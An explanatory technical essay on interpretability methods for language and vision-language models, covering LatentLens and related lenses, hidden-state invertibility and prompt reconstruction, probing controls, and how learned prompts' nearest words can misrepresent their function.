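A vision encoder divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. A small network called a connector converts each vector into one with as many dimensions as the language model's embeddings. The language model then receives the sequence

$$[p_1,\dots,p_m,\;e_1,\dots,e_n],$$

where the $p_i$ come from patches and the $e_j$ are the input embeddings of the accompanying text. Each patch has a hidden state at every layer, just as a word does.

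Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector in nine such models. They trained it on captioned images to help the frozen language model predict each next word of the caption. This objective does not require a patch's vector to resemble any word's. The vector for a patch of a clock tower could lie far from every text vector, as long as the model still produced the right caption.

### Three pools, one procedure

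EmbeddingLens, LogitLens and LatentLens all score a patch's hidden state $h$ against every vector in a reference pool and return the descriptions of the top $k$. They differ only in the scoring function and the pool, which for EmbeddingLens and LogitLens comes from a model's vocabulary.

| Method | Reference pool | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embedding table | Cosine | Vocabulary entries |
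| LogitLens | Output matrix | Dot product | Vocabulary entries |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in captions | Cosine | Words in their captions |

The two vocabulary pools have one vector per entry and stay the same whichever layer the patch's hidden state comes from. The caption pool has many vectors per word, taken from several layers. For a patch of a clock tower, LatentLens can return "clocks" from the caption "stone tower with gold clocks". The language models use only earlier words as context, so the vector for "clocks" can reflect the stone tower but not any words that follow "clocks" in a caption.

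The LogitLens often returns a plausible next token instead of a description. In an image of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch showing that word, while the LogitLens returned continuations such as "es" and "potato".

To build the caption pool, the researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through each language model. They stored hidden states from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer so that common words such as "the" would not fill the pool. The captions contain about 27,000 different tokens, so the pool has at most 4.3 million vectors.

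### Judging whether a word fits

The nine controlled models combine three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). The researchers also tested six public models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took one patch from each of 100 images and repeated the search at several layers.

GPT-5 then judged the top five words. It received the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and a close-up of the box. It could label a word concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what the box shows) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A patch counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words received any of these labels. For LatentLens, GPT-5 received the words without their captions, because full captions led it to report connections that weren't there.

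The researchers checked GPT-5's verdicts against their own on 1,020 cases and found 84.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51%. This is substantial agreement, but about one verdict in six still differed, and the human judges were the researchers themselves.

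### What the three pools found

Across all 15 models and all tested layers, LatentLens made 68% of patches interpretable, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for LogitLens. In the controlled models, LatentLens scores mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across layers, though some OLMo models dropped to about 53% at the last layer.

The vocabulary pools were much less consistent. EmbeddingLens scored 34–62% in the OLMo models but under 20% in the Qwen2 models. LogitLens stayed below 25% in the early layers of every model, then reached 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. In the public model Molmo-72B, EmbeddingLens averaged 70%, close to LatentLens's 78%, so the choice of pool matters less in some models.

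The researchers also tried the Tuned Lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that the LogitLens better predicts the model's final output, but this didn't close the gap.

| Model | LogitLens | Tuned Lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 with SigLIP | 7% | 9% | 62% |
| Llama3 with DINOv2 | 7% | 6% | 77% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 11% | 7% | 74% |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34% | 25% | 72% |

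DINOv2 learned from images without any text, yet its patches were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders. Captions from models with DINOv2 averaged only 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP. A high share of interpretable patches therefore doesn't mean that a model describes images well.

The share of interpretable patches is also more stable than the nearest words themselves. When the researchers retrained the connector between OLMo and CLIP from a different random seed, the share hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of a patch's five nearest words stayed the same. A purely linear connector also gave nearly the same share, with 2.1 words in common.

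### Why early patches match middle layers

The caption pool includes words from several layers, so LatentLens also shows which layer's words a patch most resembles. Patches that have just entered the model tend to match words from its middle layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, for example, most neighbours of input patches came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six public models as well, although in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

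One reason may be that patches change little in the early layers. In the controlled models, the cosine similarity between a patch's hidden state and its input vector often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. So a patch that resembles middle-layer text at layer 8 must already have resembled it at the input.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, link this stability to vector length. Patch vectors are much longer than word vectors, and adding an update of length 1 to a vector of length 100 turns it by less than one degree. When they shrank the patch vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them much as they change word vectors, but the model did worse at image understanding. They also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which patches skipped the first few layers. The version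 in which patches entered at layer 5 had an average benchmark score of 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original model, so the early layers seem to add little for patches.

The layer comparison needs some caution, because if the hidden states at one layer share a strong common direction with the patches, that layer will supply most of the neighbours regardless of what the image shows. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 whichever layer the patch came from. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few dimensions dominated the cosines, but hubs later proved a serious problem in some of the public models.

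### The November 2026 correction

LatentLens originally did much worse in some public models than in the controlled ones. It averaged 86% in Molmo-7B-D but 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The paper left the reason to future research.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, encountered the same weakness in September. Their method for reading patches scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, though the two were roughly equal on three other models. They also found that some patches in Qwen3-VL-8B had blank tokens as their nearest neighbours, so they retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that were not blank. This filter would not remove a hub that was a real word.

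In November, Krojer and colleagues updated the LatentLens paper, tracing the low scores to hubs. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a few caption vectors were the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the image showed. To correct for this, they standardised each dimension using separate means and standard deviations for patches and words, calculated from held-out inputs. With the same judge and images, interpretability in the three models then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers.

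Suppose, for example, that a patch of sky has the vector (10, 1) and a patch of tyre has (10, −1). The pool contains "cloud" at (1, 2), "wheel" at (1, −2) and "of" at (7, 0). The patch vectors average (10, 0) and the word vectors average (3, 0).

| Word compared with the sky patch | Original cosine | Cosine after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| of | 0.995 | 0 |
| cloud | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| wheel | 0.36 | −0.71 |

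Before the correction, "of" is the nearest word to both patches. Afterwards, the sky patch is nearest to "cloud" and the tyre patch to "wheel". Subtracting the averages is enough here, but real data may also need to be divided by the standard deviation.

The correction also changes what a match means. It uses separate averages for patches and words, which removes any constant gap between them. In the example, "cloud" differs from the average word in roughly the way the sky patch differs from the average patch, but the original vectors are still far apart. The corrected scores are therefore good evidence that patches and words are arranged similarly, but weaker evidence that the language model receives patches as something close to words, because its layers process the original vectors.

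The update covers only LatentLens in the three models with the largest drops. Standardising might also help the vocabulary pools, so the fairest comparison would apply it to all three methods in all 15 models. The overall 68% seems to include the original low scores, so the corrected average would probably be a few points higher.

### Does the caption pool have an advantage?

Krojer and colleagues chose Visual Genome captions because the captions describe things people can see. A model's vocabulary also contains pieces of computer code, such as ".urlencoded", which are unlikely to describe a photograph. LatentLens can also use the caption to complete a word fragment, turning "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry", while the other methods return only the fragment.

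The gap between 68% and 32% therefore combines the effects of context, a more visual vocabulary and complete words. Restricting the embedding table search to words that occur in the captions would help separate these effects. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may also explain why nouns make up 45–50% of the neighbours. They have released a broader pool of text but report no scores for it in the paper.

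However, visual words alone don't guarantee a high score. With the same pool and judge, the connector between OLMo and CLIP produced interpretable patches 12% of the time after 100 training steps and 75% after 6,000.

Another result suggests a higher baseline. The researchers trained a version of this model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. None of its patches' neighbours matched those in the captioning model, but GPT-5 still rated about 38% of its patches as interpretable, compared with 72% for the captioning model. The words GPT-5 accepted were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

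The paper has no control in which the judge sees the five words for one patch alongside a different picture. If words for a beach scene often passed as descriptions of a kitchen, much of the 68% would come from words that suit almost any photograph. The experiment with smaller pools makes this control more important. In three of the controlled models, LatentLens scored 72% with the full pool, 67% with a random 1% of it, and 58% with 0.1%, which is at most about 4,300 vectors. Such a small pool can contain few precise descriptions, so the judge must have accepted many approximate ones.

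### One fitting word in five

Accepting one fitting word out of five also sets a fairly low bar. If each word had the same independent probability $p$ of fitting, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^5 .$$

A success rate of 68% would then require only about one word in five to fit. Neighbouring words are often similar, so when one fits, the others are probably more likely to fit too, and the true share of fitting words could be higher. Reporting that share for each method would resolve this uncertainty.

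The judge's labels are also broad. Under its instructions, abstract matches include "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". Across the nine controlled models and Qwen2-VL, 65% of the matches were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global. The most frequent abstract matches were "foreground" and "background", which fit most photographs.

Fan and colleagues used a much stricter test. They took patches inside the bounding boxes of labelled objects and checked whether the exact label was among the five nearest entries in the input embedding table. About 2% of the patches passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. These figures are not directly comparable with the 32% for EmbeddingLens, because the models and images differ, but they show how much the result depends on the definition of success.

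The exact-label test is probably too strict, because a patch of a bicycle wheel may reasonably lie closer to "wheel" than to "bicycle". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds that hidden states in vision-language models usually hold more information about a concept than the token for its name expresses. It therefore represents each concept by a set of tokens that includes inflections, aliases and translations. Checking LatentLens neighbours against such a set would be stricter than the current judge but would not require a single exact word.

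Some patches may contain nothing for a word to describe. Fan and colleagues report that about 40% of patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B have almost the same vectors whatever the image, and that removing them does not lower average benchmark scores. With LatentLens, between 55% and 62% of this model's patches are judged interpretable, close to the 60% that remain. If the interpretable patches are largely those remaining ones, LatentLens is finding words where there is content to describe, but if many of the image-independent patches are also judged interpretable, the judge accepts too many patches.

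### Does the model use what the words describe?

An image patch can lie close to a fitting word without that closeness affecting the model's answers. In a plain-language summary for the conference, Krojer and colleagues write that they expected a language model to understand images only by "translating" them into meaningful words, and that this hypothesis "proved correct". They are more cautious in the paper's limitations, where they write that they did not study whether the interpretations affect the model's behaviour and so cannot show that such a translation is necessary. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable patches to compare the effects on captions, but left out the results as too preliminary.

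*VisLens* (2026) describes a case in which a model did not use information that was readable from its image patches. When the model was given a question about the colour of a person's trousers, its answer was that no person was present, although a Tuned Lens reading of the relevant patches returned "pants", "shorts", "trousers" and "black". VisLens uses such readings to crop the image around the relevant area and reruns the question on the crop, which makes the information easier for the model to use.

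The evidence of an effect on behaviour is stronger for another way of reading patches. Feucht and colleagues identified the attention components that models use to transcribe words in images and combined their weights into one matrix, $L$. Applying the LogitLens to $Lh$ instead of $h$ produced fitting words even at the input layer and for patches without text.

They then used an approximate inverse of $L$ to find a direction $v$ for each concept, and replaced one concept with another in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL models:

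$$h' = h-\lambda v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}},
\qquad \lambda=\frac{h\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new concept and had to be greater than 1 for the edit to work well. After one edit, a model described a photograph of a tractor as a surreal image of a revolver modified to look like a car. In a test on 256 images, these edits worked better than edits based directly on the output matrix.

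The directions therefore affect what the model writes, but they come from its attention weights, not from caption neighbours. Krojer and colleagues suggest a similar test for LatentLens, which would push a patch towards the neighbours of another object and check whether the caption changes. They expect it to succeed often.

### Spoken words

Speech allows a stricter test because the correct word is known. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sentences that switch between text and speech, with the speech encoded as tokens from a set of 500 units. Each word in a mixed sentence appears as either text or speech, never both. The models are trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech.

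The researchers used the logit lens, linear probes and a version of LatentLens to look for the text of each spoken word in the hidden states of its speech tokens. In this version of LatentLens, they averaged each word's hidden states over its occurrences in ordinary text to get one vector per word at every layer. They then ranked the words by cosine similarity to the speech token's hidden state at the same layer. The pool of candidate words contained the words under test and random distractors, so it did not favour visual words.

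A word counted as recovered if it appeared in the top ten for any of its speech tokens at any layer. This rule is generous because a typical word had six speech tokens and the Llama model had 28 layers, so the word could appear in any of about 170 lists. The researchers therefore applied the same rule to other words of similar frequency, a control that the image study lacks.

The tests used 282 short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections. The fractions in the table are the share of mixed sentences in each model's training data.

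| Model and speech | Current word: logit lens | LatentLens | Probe | Next word: logit lens | LatentLens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1/3, synthetic | 62% | 68% | 88% | 24% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama 1/3, natural | 72% | 40% | 89% | 27% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama 2/3, synthetic | 49% | 72% | 82% | 16% | 34% | 32% |
| Llama 2/3, natural | 58% | 52% | 88% | 17% | 28% | 59% |
| Qwen 1/3, synthetic | 33% | 59% | 87% | 7% | 35% | 31% |
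| Qwen 1/3, natural | 41% | 44% | 88% | 17% | 29% | 57% |

All three methods recover the current word more often than the next one, and they recover it best in the intermediate layers. They also recover it much more often than the control words. For the first Llama model, LatentLens recovered the current word in 68% of synthetic cases and 40% of natural ones, compared with 15% and 6% for the controls. This is good evidence that the hidden states of speech tokens encode the identity of the written word.

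From synthetic to natural recordings, the logit lens scores for the current word rise in every model, but the LatentLens scores fall. The control scores for LatentLens fall too, possibly because the pool contains more competing words, but this explains only part of the drop. LatentLens scores also vary with the type of recording. With the first Llama model, LatentLens recovered 76% of current words in the VCTK collection of natural speech but only 25% in recordings of Wikipedia articles.

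The probes' advantage with next words may come partly from their training data, which was 5 million examples from People's Speech, one of the seven natural collections. For the first Llama model, the probe recovered 71% of next words in that collection and 39–58% in the others.

Logit lens readings also show how recognition can develop over the course of a spoken word. In one model, the reading for "teacher" began as "tea", became "teach" and ended as "teacher". The reading for "lime" passed through "lie" and then produced "line", a similar-sounding error.

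Models with higher logit lens scores for the current word also did better on a test of spoken factual knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues stress that this does not show that the models use the text-like information to answer.

They also varied how the Llama model was trained and measured the effect with the logit lens alone. Recovery of the current word was 49% when a model started from a trained text model and one third of its data was mixed sentences. It was 4% without mixed sentences and 2% when the model started from random weights. They conclude that this transcription emerges most clearly when text training is combined with mixed sentences. But the logit lens can miss a lot. In the image results for Llama3 with DINOv2, it found fitting words for 7% of patches, while LatentLens found them for 77%. The low-scoring speech models may therefore represent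 the words in a form that cannot be read through the output matrix. Repeating the comparison with LatentLens would test this.

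## Recovering the input word from a hidden state

A hidden state can contain information that its nearest neighbours don't reveal. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each occur in two contexts, and every hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 5 in one context and −5 in the other. The second is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Each state's nearest neighbour is then the state for the other word in the same context, even though the second coordinate identifies the input word.

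| Compared with (5, 1), "cat" in context one | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −1), "dog" in context one | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| (−5, 1), "cat" in context two | 10.0 | −0.92 |
| (−5, −1), "dog" in context two | 10.2 | −1.00 |

The nearest neighbour of every state, including (5, 1), comes from a different input word by either measure, but the sign of the second coordinate identifies the word without error.

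Rescaling a coordinate changes the neighbours, as in the earlier example with "is" and "are". Dividing the first coordinate by ten makes the other "cat" state the nearest. A search that fails on raw hidden states can therefore succeed after a linear map.

### Searching for the input token in BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tried both kinds of search on the 12-layer BERT-Base, using 408 pairs of English sentences with 21,723 tokens in total. For each token's hidden state, they found the nearest neighbour among the input vectors of the same sentence pair and counted a success if it was that token's own input vector. With about 58 candidates per search, a random guess would be right 1.7% of the time.

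BERT's input vectors combine a word's embedding with an embedding for its position, so two occurrences of "the" have different input vectors and the search has to find the right one. A success can therefore reflect position as well as the word. Brunner and colleagues argue that position alone doesn't explain the successes, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of the information about position after layer 3, while most tokens remain recoverable in every layer.

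With raw hidden states, the search worked well up to layer 4, and its success rate then fell steadily. The researchers next trained a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer to turn a hidden state $h$ into the token's input vector. They searched from the result, choosing the candidate

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_j \, \cos(A_\ell h,\, x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the input vector at position $j$. At the last layer this recovered 93% of the tokens, in sentences that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Recovery was less successful with Euclidean distance. A non-linear map for layer 11, for example, reached 82%.

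The maps also show that the encoding changes with depth. A matrix trained on layer 1 recovered less than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12. A matrix trained on layer 12 worked better on most earlier layers than on layer 12 itself.

The 93% comes from a search over only about 58 candidates. Li and Subramani's probes, which identified a word's base form only 51% of the time at the top of BERT-Base, had a harder task because they chose among all the base forms in the data. Searching the full vocabulary would probably give a figure lower than 93%.

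Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each hidden state depends on each input token. They measured how strongly the hidden state $e_j$ responds to small changes in the input vector $x_i$, as a share of its response to all inputs:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For 30% of tokens, another token influenced the last layer's hidden state more than the token itself did. The linear map failed to recover only 7% of tokens, so at least about 23% were recoverable despite another token's stronger influence. These tokens resemble the "cat" and "dog" states, where the word is easy to identify but contributes little to distance.

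### Why different prompts have different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result for transformers that use only earlier words as context, such as GPT-2 and Llama. Under the paper's assumptions, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final-layer hidden state at the last token, so the map from prompts to these states is injective with probability one.

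A model with a single weight $w$ shows why. Let the embedding of "a" be 1 and that of "b" be 2. The last token's hidden state is its own embedding plus $w$ times the previous token's embedding.

| Prompt | Hidden state | With $w = 0.2$ | With $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a | $1 + w$ | 1.2 | 4 |
| a b | $2 + w$ | 2.2 | 5 |
| b a | $1 + 2w$ | 1.4 | 7 |
| b b | $2 + 2w$ | 2.4 | 8 |

Two of these prompts have the same state only if $w$ is exactly −1, 0 or 1, which has zero probability if $w$ is drawn at random from a continuous range. When $w = 0.2$, each prompt's nearest neighbour ends in the same letter as the prompt. When $w = 3$, it ends in the other letter, although the four states are still distinct and anyone who knows $w$ can work out both letters from the state.

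The proof for real transformers follows the same idea. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's state under the weights $\theta$, and consider

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 .$$

All the components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $g$ is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts. If the last tokens differ, they reduce the state to an embedding plus a position. If the prompts first differ earlier, they make one attention head focus almost entirely on that difference. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the combined set of exceptional weights for all pairs also has no volume. The researchers then show that gradient descent steps cannot map a region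 with volume to a set without any, so training preserves the property.

The theorem's assumptions include a finite vocabulary and context length, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. The theorem does not cover recurrent networks, or BERT and translation encoders, which also use later words as context. One can also build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding, so that swapping them leaves every hidden state unchanged.

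Individual transformer components can map different vectors to the same output. One common form of normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's average, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore distinguishes strict invertibility, which transformers lack, from invertibility on the inputs they receive in practice. The theorem covers only sequences of tokens, which are a tiny part of all possible vectors.

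von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to the last token's state at each layer separately. In this idealised setting, hidden states generally determine the whole prompt in early and late layers alike.

### Rebuilding the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and every token's hidden state at one layer. It recovers the prompt from left to right. At each position it appends a candidate token to the text recovered so far, runs the model, and compares the resulting state with the observed one. When they match, it keeps the token and moves to the next position.

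In the one-weight model with $w = 3$, suppose the observed states are 1 and 5. The first token has nothing before it, so its state is its embedding, and 1 is the embedding of "a". For the second token, "a" would give a state of 4 and "b" would give 5, so the prompt is "a b". Recovering a prompt of $T$ tokens with a vocabulary of size $V$ takes at most $T \times V$ trials. SIPIT usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

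The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of which were random strings. It recovered every prompt exactly, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 test prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. On these models it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average, which is about 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

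They also searched 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, for identical last-token states and found none in any model or layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every vocabulary entry to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

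SIPIT does not recover a prompt from the last token's state alone. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

A nearest-neighbour search can also go wrong during recovery. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, first look for any input vector that reproduces the observed GPT-2 state, whether or not it belongs to a real token. They then test the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that vector. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most errors involved frequent function words, which have many close neighbours in the embedding table. The correct token was usually near the top of the list but not first.

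### What a fall in neighbour overlap can mean

A fall in neighbour overlap alone does not show that the input has been lost. For models covered by the theorem, the better explanation is that the layers have changed which differences between inputs are large. This applies to the middle layers that Cheng and colleagues say "no longer contain" the initial information. No such theorem covers translation encoders, but low coverage does not establish a loss there either, as the toy language showed.

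Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so information can actually be lost. In the example at the start, rounding every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 5 turns both (5, 1) and (5, −1) into (5, 0), so the word can no longer be recovered, although the context can.

Von Strauss tested whether rounding hidden states makes those of different prompts identical, using a sample of up to 100,000 prompts. No two prompts had the same state at the usual 16-bit precision or after rounding to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 pairs of identical states, mostly in deeper layers. This is compatible with SIPIT's success with 4-bit weights, because a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded states. The 4-bit test may exaggerate the loss, because it used equally spaced levels across the whole range of values in a layer, so one very large value made the spacing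 coarser for every dimension.

Even at 16-bit precision, some different prompts must share the same hidden state. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Each token is one of about 128,000 vocabulary entries, or roughly 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. This limit hardly matters for the studies discussed here, because nearly all of those prompts are meaningless strings and identifying just the current word takes at most 17 bits.

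### Recoverable information that the output doesn't use

An observer may be able to recover information from a hidden state that the model never uses. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked them to answer in one word whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted almost every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

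Distance also gives a different weight to each direction than the model's predictions do. For a small change $\delta$ in a hidden state, the squared distance is $\delta^\top \delta$, which treats all directions equally. The change in the predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta ,$$

where the matrix $F$ gives more weight to directions that affect the predictions more. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, examined the 128 most sensitive directions in ten language models. They accounted for about as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would. His estimates of the directions were unstable for the largest models, so this is only a rough guide.

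Hidden states can also contain information before the model can use it in its output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training, using 320 prompts that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 of 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states identified the subject as singular or plural with 93% accuracy. The model chose correctly between "is" and "are" 50% of the time, no better than chance. By step 2,000, both were 100% accurate.

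The model compares the two verbs by computing

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are rows of the output matrix. The probe can learn any direction that separates singular from plural, but the model can use only the difference between these two rows. In the four-state example, a difference of (0, 1) would separate "cat" from "dog" every time. A difference of (1, 0) would respond only to context and be right half the time.

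He et al. attribute part of such delays to the output matrix, which is also still being trained. In models with 31 million parameters, raising only that matrix's learning rate closed a similar gap sooner. For subject number in Pythia-6.9B, a slow output matrix is probably not the whole explanation. At step 512, even the best output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint scored only 49% on the same hidden states. So the hidden states may also have had to change before the output could reflect the subject's number.

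### What distance adds, and where probes fail

The injectivity theorem makes recoverability a poor way to compare layers. If every layer determines the prompt, the input is equally recoverable from all of them. Neighbour lists can show how the layers organise it differently. In the one-weight model, they show that the last letter dominates when $w = 0.2$ and the previous letter dominates when $w = 3$, while a perfect recovery method would give the same result for both weights.

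Large differences between states are also more robust to error. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error in each observed state is less than half the smallest distance between the states for any two candidate tokens. Smaller errors can erase information that barely affects distance, as rounding the "cat" and "dog" states showed. A neighbour list can therefore help show what information would survive noise or coarse rounding, even though it doesn't establish what information the model uses.

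Probes have their own weakness, which injectivity makes more serious. Belinkov's concern was that a probe might memorise its training data. If the hidden state determines the whole prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could also reconstruct the text and solve the task itself. For example, it could find the subject of a sentence or the larger of two numbers even if the model had never computed either.

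Even a linear probe can do part of the task. He and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and trained probes to predict which number was correct. They fitted the same type of probe to the model before training, when its weights were still random.

| Task | Probe, untrained model | Probe, trained model | Trained model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number, simple prompts | 60% | 100% | 100% |
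| Greater of two numbers | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Smaller of two numbers | 86% | 100% | 45% |
| True or false: one number is greater | 89% | 99% | 51% |

An untrained model has learned nothing about numbers. He et al. suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from the labels, because individual numbers appeared in both its training and test data. The probe's perfect scores on the trained model therefore don't show that the model compares the numbers, even though the probe is linear and the test pairs were new.

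For subject number, the probe's accuracy started at 60% and reached 93% by step 512, so most of its success depends on what the model had learned by then. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. Together, these controls make it unlikely that the probe solved the task on its own, but neither shows that the model uses the direction the probe found.

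## Vectors whose nearest words do not match their function

A vector's nearest words can suggest a meaning unrelated to its effect on the model. The clearest examples are learned prompts, which are vectors that researchers tune to make a language model do a task. A direct search of the embedding table often gives misleading results for these vectors, even though they enter the model at the same point as input embeddings and so should suit the method better than hidden states from higher layers do.

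### How researchers train and read a prompt

A user can instruct a language model in words, for example by writing "Is this review positive or negative?" before a film review. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) replaced such words with vectors that need not match any vocabulary entry. The model receives these vectors before the input embeddings of the text. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the prompt vectors to make the correct answers more probable. With an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder-decoder transformer, learned prompts matched full retraining on a set of language tasks with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters.

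A written prompt becomes a list of vectors when the model looks up its embeddings, and a learned prompt is already one, so the words nearest to a learned prompt's vectors might describe the task. Using cosine similarity, Lester and colleagues found that a prompt vector's five nearest words were often closely related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters. The researchers concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations, though the nearest words for a whole prompt, read in order, made little sense.

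Some of the neighbouring words did fit the task. About a fifth of the questions in one yes-or-no set were on nature or science, and prompts for that set often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as neighbours. When the researchers started a prompt vector at the embedding of a possible answer, that answer was often still a neighbour after training, but it could simply have been left over from the start. Possible answers also appeared near prompts that started from random values, which is better evidence that training moved the vectors towards relevant words.

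### Prompts that spell out an unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether a prompt could do one task while its nearest words spelled out something else. They trained each prompt $p$ to minimise

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of a chosen text $t$, and $L$ is the number of vectors. The second term keeps the prompt close to the text, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Most experiments used $\gamma = 0.01$.

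The researchers used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. They chose 62 texts unrelated to the tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length with $\gamma = 0$. Both kinds of prompt started from the embeddings of the chosen text. After training, they replaced each vector with the vocabulary entry with which it had the highest dot product, and measured the word overlap with the chosen text as an F1 score.

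| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The nearest words to one prompt for rating films exactly matched a line of computer code, and the prompt had an accuracy of 50.5%. Tying prompts to correct descriptions of their tasks did not help either, as the average relative loss was 1.6%, compared with about 1.4% for unrelated texts.

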